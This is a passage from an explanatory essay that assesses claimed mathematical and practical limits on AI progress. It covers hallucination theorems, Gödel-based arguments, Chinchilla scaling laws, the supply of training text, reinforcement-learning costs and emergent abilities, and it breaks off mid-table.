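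*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) contains a more pessimistic result. For some collections of formal languages, for every algorithm there is an adversary that can prevent it from ever producing a correct string. This is again a worst case. Text on the web contains many errors, but nobody has arranged all of it to defeat a particular training program.

None of these theorems limits how well a model can write code or plan an attack, and hallucination isn't a good reason to feel safe. Xu and colleagues treat it as a reason for regulation and urgent safety research, because a confident mistake can do serious harm.

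### A mathematical ceiling for agents?

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) comes much closer to the ceiling claim. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote the paper with his son Varin. It attracted little notice until *Wired* featured it months later. Landymore then covered it under the headline *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, and noted that it had not been peer-reviewed.

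"Hallucination Stations" estimates that a model reading *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, performs about *N*<sup>2</sup>*d* operations, whatever the tokens say. A small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. The paper argues that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than it performs. In its theorem, a model or agent will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes on the order of *n*<sup>3</sup> steps or more, where *n* is smaller than *N*. The one-paragraph proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which established that computers can solve more problems when given substantially more time.

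The time-hierarchy theorem is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the estimate of *N*<sup>2</sup>*d* is for a single pass and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that models can solve more problems with more passes. Sikka and Sikka leave a proper analysis of reasoning models for later, but don't expect them to overcome the limit. One of their reasons is that each pass is still limited, but a series of limited steps can solve a larger problem, as in long multiplication. Their other reason, that models may write far too few tokens for many complex tasks, is a fair point about how much computation these tasks need.

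One of their own examples takes fewer operations than the model performs in a single pass. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the usual method takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. Writing both grids into the prompt takes at least 2*n*<sup>2</sup> tokens, so by their estimate the model performs at least 4*n*<sup>4</sup>*d* operations, which is always more than *n*<sup>3</sup>. The model may still get the answer wrong, but not because it performs too few operations.

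Another example is checking that a given route is the shortest through 20 cities. There are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible routes, and neither a person nor a language model could compare them all. Sikka and Sikka exclude methods that avoid comparing every route, but a real agent can use them. One that mathematicians published in 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can easily do.

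They concede that several models working together can achieve more than one, and they mention efforts to combine models with more rigorous software. One of their references for this is Vianai Systems, where Vishal Sikka works, so people who announce limits on AI may also have something to sell.

Some tasks are probably too hard for any AI. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a superhuman system couldn't violate the laws of computational complexity, and give decrypting a message as an example. If cryptographers are right about how hard that is, a superintelligence couldn't crack good encryption by calculation alone, though it could still steal the password, as human attackers often do.

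### Can a machine learn human behaviour?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove a limit on training. It concludes that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any AI system built in the near future is at best a decoy. In the trade publication Computable, Iris van Rooij calls human-level AI "impossible", and the article reports that there will never be enough computing power to create it by machine learning.

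The argument imagines an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon$$

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the appropriate ones for that situation, and *ε* is a small margin. She doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues nonetheless argue that no practical method exists, because anyone who had one could use it to distinguish data that a short program can predict perfectly from data that no short program can predict much better than chance. Computer scientists already consider that problem intractable.

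*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The intractable problem allows any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including data scrambled by a cipher. The engineer only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Records of people playing chess, for example, follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no practical method can learn every pattern, but not that human behaviour is one of the patterns it can't learn.

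To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the photo labels in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also establish that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which programs have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

A defender could reply that people sometimes carry out complicated procedures whose results look random, so at least part of human behaviour may be impossible to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people often need pen and paper for such procedures, and that learning may become easier if the examples include what they write down. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, and nobody knows how hard human behaviour is to learn in general.

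The theorem also fits badly with what models already do. It sets such a low bar that current language models seem to clear it in a wide range of situations, even if one calls them decoys. A system could also be dangerous without human-like cognition.

Guerzhoy connects the problem with the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose, for example, that a function gives 0 or 1 for each combination of three yes-or-no inputs, and a program has seen the right output for seven of the eight combinations. Two functions fit those seven outputs, one giving 0 for the eighth combination and the other giving 1. Averaged over both, every way of guessing is right half the time. More generally, according to the theorem, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen when results are averaged over all possible functions.

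This applies to people as much as to machines. Both can beat chance because the world is not a random choice from all possible functions, and because they start out finding some patterns more easily than others, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for general intelligence, but he knows of no proof that finding one is impossible.

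### Gödel's theorem and the limits of mathematics

The most famous of these arguments is about the human mind. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that is rich enough for arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about numbers. His example was, in effect, "This system can't prove this statement." The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so the mind can't be a computer program.

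The standard reply is that mathematicians can see only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, which a program can also prove. To know that the statement is true, they would have to know that the system describing their own reasoning is consistent, and people often turn out to hold contradictory beliefs. The theorem also limits only systems that never contradict themselves, and language models frequently contradict themselves. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on the scientific truths that AI systems can prove, and describes these limits as similar to those on humans.

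Some impossibility theorems are reasons for alarm, so sceptics should be careful with them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists incompleteness and no-free-lunch theorems alongside results about the unpredictability of superhuman AI and the impossibility of containing it. The alarming results can have the same weakness as the proofs of a ceiling. Even if no program can check every conceivable program for danger, a developer needs to check only the system they have built.

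The October 2026 essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* restates an earlier book's argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible because creating it would require us to model systems that mathematics can't adequately model. The essay dismisses as exaggeration the idea that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction.

It may well be true that no set of equations can capture a human brain in detail, but training a network doesn't require such equations, and neither did evolution. An imperfect model can be very useful, as weather forecasts are. So the claim about mathematics doesn't settle how capable a machine could become without an adequate model of the mind. People can find that out only by testing the machines. The essay goes on to dispute the tests, arguing that recent audits have undermined the evidence from benchmarks.

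## Are the returns to scaling running out?

A method can stall long before it reaches any mathematical limit if the next improvement costs more than anyone will pay. Researchers have measured the resources needed to improve language models. They train many models of different sizes, record the loss of each, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts loss from the number of parameters, the quantity of text or the amount of computation. Both sides of the dispute rely on scaling laws.

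### What a hundred times the computation buys

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first number, 1.69, usually written *E*, is the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody who reads "She opened the door and saw" can be sure of the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text.

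Chinchilla, the model built to test these results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. At that scale, the two penalties are about 0.083 and 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the text by ten shrinks the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. The computation needed for training rises about a hundredfold, because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text.

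The improvement looks small for a hundred times the computation because most of the loss is a floor of 1.69 that it can never go below. The distance to that floor has halved, from 0.25 to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase roughly halves it again. The returns diminish, but the formula contains no point at which they stop.

| Parameters and tokens | Computation | Loss, original formula | Loss, re-estimate |
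|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion, 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The last column uses a correction from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They recovered about 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected estimate of the floor is about 1.82, slightly above the loss that the original formula predicts for the model with 700 billion parameters. Researchers can only extrapolate to the floor, so they don't know exactly where it is.

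The practical advice has held up better. Both the re-estimate and the size of Chinchilla imply about 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that discrepancies of up to 15.2% in the parameter counts did not meaningfully change that ratio.

### Why loss is a poor guide to abilities

The formula predicts the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens are routine. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 1% while a larger one gives it 90%. The larger model can usually do sums that the smaller one can't, and the loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1. But the average over all thousand tokens falls by only 0.0045. Slightly better punctuation could produce the same change, so nobody could tell from the average alone that the model had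 learned arithmetic.

The 2026 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the fall in loss as smooth and predictable, but also lists results that make the effects of scaling less simple. They include emergent abilities, which appear only in larger models, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task. A small gain in accuracy at each step can also let a model finish much longer tasks.

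Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that each task has its own ceiling on reliability, set by how far the available context determines the answer. Some apparent limits on models therefore come from missing information that people could provide. For example, no model can work out a colleague's phone number, however large it is, but it can copy the number if someone adds a directory to the prompt.

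### The argument from small exponents

*The wall confronting large language models*, by two specialists in computer simulation (Coveney and Succi, 2025), makes the most direct mathematical case that scaling has become hopeless. It uses an earlier scaling law, published by OpenAI in 2020, in which loss has no floor and is proportional to 1/*N*<sup>*α*</sup>. *N* can stand for parameters, data or computation, and *α* is below 0.1 in each case.

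With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the loss tenfold takes 10<sup>1/0.1</sup>, or ten billion, times the resources. For computation the exponent is about 0.05, so the multiple is 10<sup>20</sup>. In many scientific simulations the same improvement takes a hundred times the resources, which scientists already consider demanding. Coveney and Succi accept that larger models still have lower loss, but think the resources required make the approach unsustainable.

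These numbers would be much smaller if they accounted for the floor. If the floor is 1.69, no amount of computation can cut a loss of 1.94 tenfold, because most of that loss comes from the text, not the model. More computation can only shrink the distance to the floor. Cutting that distance tenfold takes about five million times the computation under the original 2022 formula, and about 400,000 times under the re-estimate. Both are enormous, but they are thousands of times smaller than ten billion.

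*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) replies to this objection. It shows that even if the true exponent is about one third, adding a floor to the loss makes the exponent look like 0.05 to 0.1 once a model is large. The mathematics is right, but the argument still fails. As the loss nears the floor, each halving of the remaining distance reduces the total loss by a smaller percentage. Measuring progress by that percentage counts the unpredictability of language as the model's error.

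Their other argument is about why the exponents are small. One can approximate a curve by joining points. Halving the gaps between them takes twice as many points along a line, four times as many across a square, and 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as many in *d* dimensions. If the error falls with the fourth power of the gap, as it does for a smooth function and straight-line segments, the exponent is about 4/*d*. Succi and colleagues estimate that roughly 100 dimensions matter in language, which gives an exponent of 0.04. This is a plausible reason to expect slow progress from size alone. They conclude that developers should build more knowledge of physics into their systems, which would be a change of method rather than the end of progress.

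Coveney and Succi also concede that loss isn't the same as error, since a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, and that their analysis leaves out reasoning models. They ask whether language models can be reliable enough for science. Someone using a model to break into computers needs much less reliability, because a thousand failed attempts may matter little if one succeeds.

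### The supply of human text

The third term of the 2022 formula shrinks only with more training text. Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both and disagrees, noting that the developers of almost all these models have relied on the public web.

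Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens. Developers can use perhaps 10% to 40% of that after removing junk and duplicates, but training on the same text several times can be worth as much as having up to five times the text. The paper's estimate of the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

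The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that continued, a single training run would use the entire stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. The date would come about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text, which many do because smaller models are cheaper to run.

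A more recent estimate of the stock is hard to find, and outsiders can't tell how much of it the best models have already used. Even in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data because the developers had not disclosed the size of the training sets.

By the 2022 formula, a model with 20 trillion parameters trained on the whole stock of 400 trillion tokens would be about 0.05 above the floor, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. Training it would take about 80,000 times Chinchilla's computation. A shortage of text is therefore a good reason to expect pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to run into trouble eventually, but it isn't evidence that the trouble starts at today's level.

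Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks contain much more text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate privacy.

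Models can generate far more text than people could write, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reviews evidence that synthetic text clusters around the most common patterns, and that the problem compounds when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. Mixing in human text appears to reduce the problem. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains models to write new text that stays faithful to human sources. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead addresses the shortage of text by spending more computation on a fixed body of it, through more passes, larger models and better safeguards against memorisation.

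Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it, as with code, because developers can keep the good attempts and discard the rest. Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably overcome the data shortage, and they cite Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% chance that a lack of data would cause scaling to stagnate. If AI improves faster in subjects where its work can be checked, the ceiling would be much higher in mathematics and programming than in anything that depends on taste. Such a ceiling would do little to ease worries about hacking, which relies on programming.

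### Did the biggest models disappoint?

At the end of 2024, press reports said that larger training runs were giving disappointing results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released early in 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. Coveney and Succi treat it as a leading example of diminishing returns, judging that it wrote better but was not substantially better at mathematics or science. It cost developers 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

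Each earlier GPT had used roughly a hundred times the training computation of the one before, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). These are outside estimates with considerable uncertainty. OpenAI does not publish these models' parameter counts, training set sizes or the computation used in each stage of training, so nobody outside the company can calculate where the models fall on a scaling law.

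*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, tested whether pre-training had stopped producing gains. It used eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within months of each other in 2024, so their differences come mostly from scale rather than better techniques. tmychow used the relation between computation and benchmark scores in these models to predict scores for GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training computation. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as predicted, or better. The comparison is rough, since two companies' models differ in more than size, but it suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they expected too much. Under the 2022 formula, ten times the computation reduces the distance to the floor by only about 30%.

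According to Epoch AI, OpenAI chose how to train GPT-5 based on cost, having found that it could get more for its money from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, on a smaller model than from another huge pre-training run. This suggests that scaling up pre-training had become relatively expensive, as a law of diminishing returns predicts, but doesn't show that it could no longer improve models.

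### The price of reasoning

Scaling up reinforcement learning may bring worse returns than scaling up pre-training did. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training "stalled out" and that reinforcement learning took its place from late 2024. Much of the benefit comes from inference-time computation, because the training teaches models to make good use of longer chains of thought. Unlike the one-time cost of training, a company has to pay for this extra computation every time somebody asks a question.

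Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds, from OpenAI's published benchmark results for its reasoning models, that reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more inference-time computation. Companies could make increases that large at first because they started from almost nothing, but he expects such increases to become impractical soon. Further gains would then have to come mainly from longer answers, which make every use more expensive.

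An online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale?*, compares this with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times more inference-time computation improves a model about as much as 100 times more training computation, which was the usual increase from one early GPT model to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, the same improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning computation. Ord calls this an educated guess.

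There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to be inefficient. In pre-training, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single mark, right or wrong. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that this reduces the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

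Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is very little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. This answers the worry that reasoning will stay expensive for ordinary users, but it only partly answers Ord, because the newest abilities are always expensive at first. High running costs restrict everyday use more than rare use, however. A government looking for one serious flaw in an enemy's software, for example, can afford a very long chain of thought.

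More systematic evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which fits success rates to an S-shaped curve. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the formula and says that the underlying experiments took more than 400,000 hours of processor time:

$$r(C)=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The success rate *r* starts at *r*<sub>0</sub> and approaches a ceiling *A* as the computation *C* increases. At *C*<sub>mid</sub> the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 70% and *B* is 1. It reaches 45% at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, about 65% with ten times that computation, and 69.5% with a hundred times, after which more training can add at most half a percentage point.

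This is a measured ceiling of the kind sceptics describe, but it applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of tasks. Some recipes improve slowly at first and then overtake faster ones because their ceiling is higher. Starting with a larger model makes the most difference. In one comparison, a much larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation to surpass a model with 8 billion parameters. So a flat curve shows only that one recipe is exhausted, and developers have to try other recipes to find out whether the whole method is.

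### Getting more from the same computation

Scaling laws assume a fixed method, but developers keep improving it. DeepMind, for example, trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, but gave it a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters and over four times as much text, which made it better on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this better balance between parameters and text was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times the computation, depending on the size of the model.

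Villalobos and colleagues report that the same work put overall algorithmic progress at about 0.4 factors of ten a year, meaning that developers needed about 2.5 times less computation each year to get the same result. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 6.3 times, so progress could have been modest or very fast.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives sceptics a better argument. It breaks down an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in a decade. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and most of the rest came from the rebalancing that produced Chinchilla. The gains were also much larger at large scale. With very little computation, ten years of better algorithms might improve efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that faster hardware would provide. Discoveries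 like the transformer can't be scheduled, and if efficiency gains depend on scale, they will shrink when scaling slows.

Other researchers measure progress by looking for newer finished models that match older ones with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) took this approach but had too few suitable models to test whether the gains depend on scale. Whether they do is still unknown, and the answer greatly affects how long progress could continue on a fixed supply of chips.

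### Chips, power and money

The computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times more computation than at the start of 2026. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes less than three years. Annual 2.5-fold gains in efficiency would cut that to less than two, if they apply equally to the largest models.

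But using 3,000 times the computation as the 2022 formula recommends would take about 55 times as much text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and 55 times that is over 800 trillion, well beyond the central estimate of the usable stock of text. Much of the extra computation would therefore have to go into synthetic data, reinforcement learning or repeated passes over the same text, whose returns are less certain.

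Better hardware won't provide most of the growth either. A 32-fold improvement in ten years is about 1.4 times a year, or less than sixfold in five years. The rest of a 3,000-fold increase would have to come from more than 500 times as many chips, or from longer training runs. If the chips for a run cost $100 million at the start, they would cost over $50 billion at the end. Chips designed for AI may well improve faster, but probably not fast enough to remove the problem. Villalobos and colleagues also list electricity supply and chip factory capacity as constraints, and note that data centres are already straining American power grids.

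Companies have some slack in how they use computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. OpenAI could make its final runs larger for a while by cutting back on experiments, though it would have fewer chances to discover a better method. The fivefold annual growth can't last indefinitely, and progress that depends on that growth will slow if money or electricity runs short. By then, however, models may be far more capable than they are today.

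## Do new abilities appear as models grow?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but this dispute is about what a model can do. A sceptic could accept every scaling law and still expect a larger model to do the same things as the last one, slightly better. In that case, models might never become dangerous, even as their loss falls smoothly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero as their training computation grew by several factors of ten, and then the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations of training. In LaMDA,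 a family of Google models, the sharp rise came at 68 billion parameters.

In another of their examples, a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no such change, so GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a ceiling on the method.

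Scale was not the only cause of such gains. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because of better training data. Wei and colleagues also warned that some abilities may never emerge, and listed dozens of tasks on which no model they looked at beat chance.

Their definition doesn't cover how a model gets its answers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that such claims assume the ability is new and general, and doesn't rest on memorised data or other shortcuts. A larger model could score higher on sums partly because it has memorised more of them.

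### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. A sum has several digits, and the usual test gives a mark only if all of them are right. If a model gets each digit or step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent of one another, it gets all *L* of them right with probability

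$$P(\text{all right}) = p^{L}$$

If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right, independently of the other steps, it has a 12% chance of finishing the task. That chance rises to 36% if the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and to 82% at 99%. A model that improved steadily from 80% to 99% on each step would go from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it, which would look like a new ability on a graph of finished tasks.

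Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect without any steps. If the probability a model gives to the right one of two options gradually rises from 45% to 55%, its mark on that question goes from 0 to 1. These two kinds of marking accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong sums, the models improved smoothly with size. They also set many more questions, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced apparent jumps in networks that classify images. These networks improved smoothly with size, but appeared to gain an ability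 suddenly when success required classifying several images correctly in a row.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested in its account of the paper that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper itself is more cautious, saying that nothing in it should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. It also acknowledges that its assumption of independent errors is false. Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the effect. On six tasks, the loss on the right answers fell even while the models' scores stayed near chance, but this didn't let them predict when the scores would rise.

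The criticism gives some reassurance because it makes sudden surprises less likely, but it doesn't support the claim that current methods have a ceiling. If a model can improve while its score stays at zero, that score is poor evidence that the model has stopped improving.

### Longer tasks

Even when the jump comes entirely from the scoring, the practical change can be real. A customer who wants a working program gets little from one that is 95% right, and someone breaking into a network has to complete the whole sequence of steps. The length of task that a model completes half the time follows from setting *p*<sup>*H*</sup> equal to one half:

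$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Success at each step | Finishes a 20-step task | Length of task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

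Sceptics can use the same algebra. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models output one token at a time). Any constant error rate above zero will eventually ruin a long enough answer, but the error rate can keep falling, and the formula sets no minimum above zero.

Both uses of the formula assume that every step is equally likely to succeed, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects its mistakes. If any of these assumptions is false, the formula's result can be wrong. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right because it does 95% of tasks perfectly and fails at every step of the rest. It will finish 95% of the 20-step tasks, but the formula gives 36%.

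Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, and the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. But by turn 15, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. If it had been 99% accurate at every turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

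The error rate had gone up as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, and it then made more mistakes of its own. A larger model was no less prone to this. Reasoning models didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do only a handful. Of the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120 and GPT-5 could do 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about one mistake in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 10,000. Both would score about 100% on a test of single steps, even though GPT-5 could do eighteen times as many additions in a turn.

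The task is artificial, and an ordinary program could do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues call success at it necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world, where a model has many possible actions and may have to notice that its plan is wrong. The models tested are also more than a year old. The experiment is good evidence that small gains in reliability can matter a great deal, but it can't show how far reliability will rise.

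### Can anyone predict a new ability?

Wei and colleagues' definition depends on what people can predict, so an ability could stop being emergent when forecasting improves. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, defines emergence by pre-training loss instead of model size. It calls an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less, so this definition puts them on the same scale.

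Du and colleagues tested models at many points during training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one English and one Chinese. Scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose. The turning point remained when they repeated the analysis with two measures that give partial credit, one of which was the probability of the right answer. The scoring rule therefore can't explain every jump, although it may explain many.

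Developers can predict a model's loss fairly well, so knowing the loss at which an ability appears helps them forecast whether a future model will have it. But finding that threshold usually requires building a model that has already crossed it. In 2024, Snell and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving small models extra training on the task in question. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have. From this pattern, the researchers could sometimes predict whether a model with up to four times the computation would have the ability without the extra training. Four times is a small increase compared with the hundredfold increases between the early GPT models.

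More recent work has found that chance plays a part. Training starts from random parameters, so training the same design many times can give different results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this with small networks and found that they fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task well and one that had not. For addition, the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. An ability may therefore seem to appear suddenly in a larger network when the larger size has only made the network more likely to learn the task well.

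*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives a mechanism for some of these jumps. On simple tasks such as copying a string, networks gained the ability abruptly, at the same time as they learned a useful pattern of attention to earlier tokens. The timing varied between training runs. When the researchers transplanted the learned pattern into an earlier version of the network, that version gained the ability ahead of time. Larger networks learned the patterns sooner and more often.

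A mechanism like this can give warning of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After one mention of "Anna Kowalska", for example, a model with this ability will predict "Kowalska" the next time it reads "Anna". To do this, a network needs a component that records at each position which token came just before it. In 30 training runs, when that component formed predicted almost perfectly which runs would gain induction early and which late. The lead time was typically 15% of the training time.

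Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the component was useful for another purpose. The component formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, so the method gave a false warning each time. A stricter rule that checked for more of the mechanism gave no false warnings. The work is careful, but it is a single-author preprint about small networks and an ability whose parts researchers already understood. Nobody has a similar list of parts for designing a pathogen or running a company, so developers still have to test the finished model for those abilities, and a poor test may miss them.

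### What does reinforcement learning add?

Most of this evidence is about pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn from a success it never has. Some people worry, and others hope, that this training therefore only makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do. If so, the base model it starts from limits what the training can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* at each attempt, the chance is

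$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With one attempt, the measure shows how reliable a model is. With hundreds, it shows which problems are within the model's reach at all. An invented example with two problems shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

| | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
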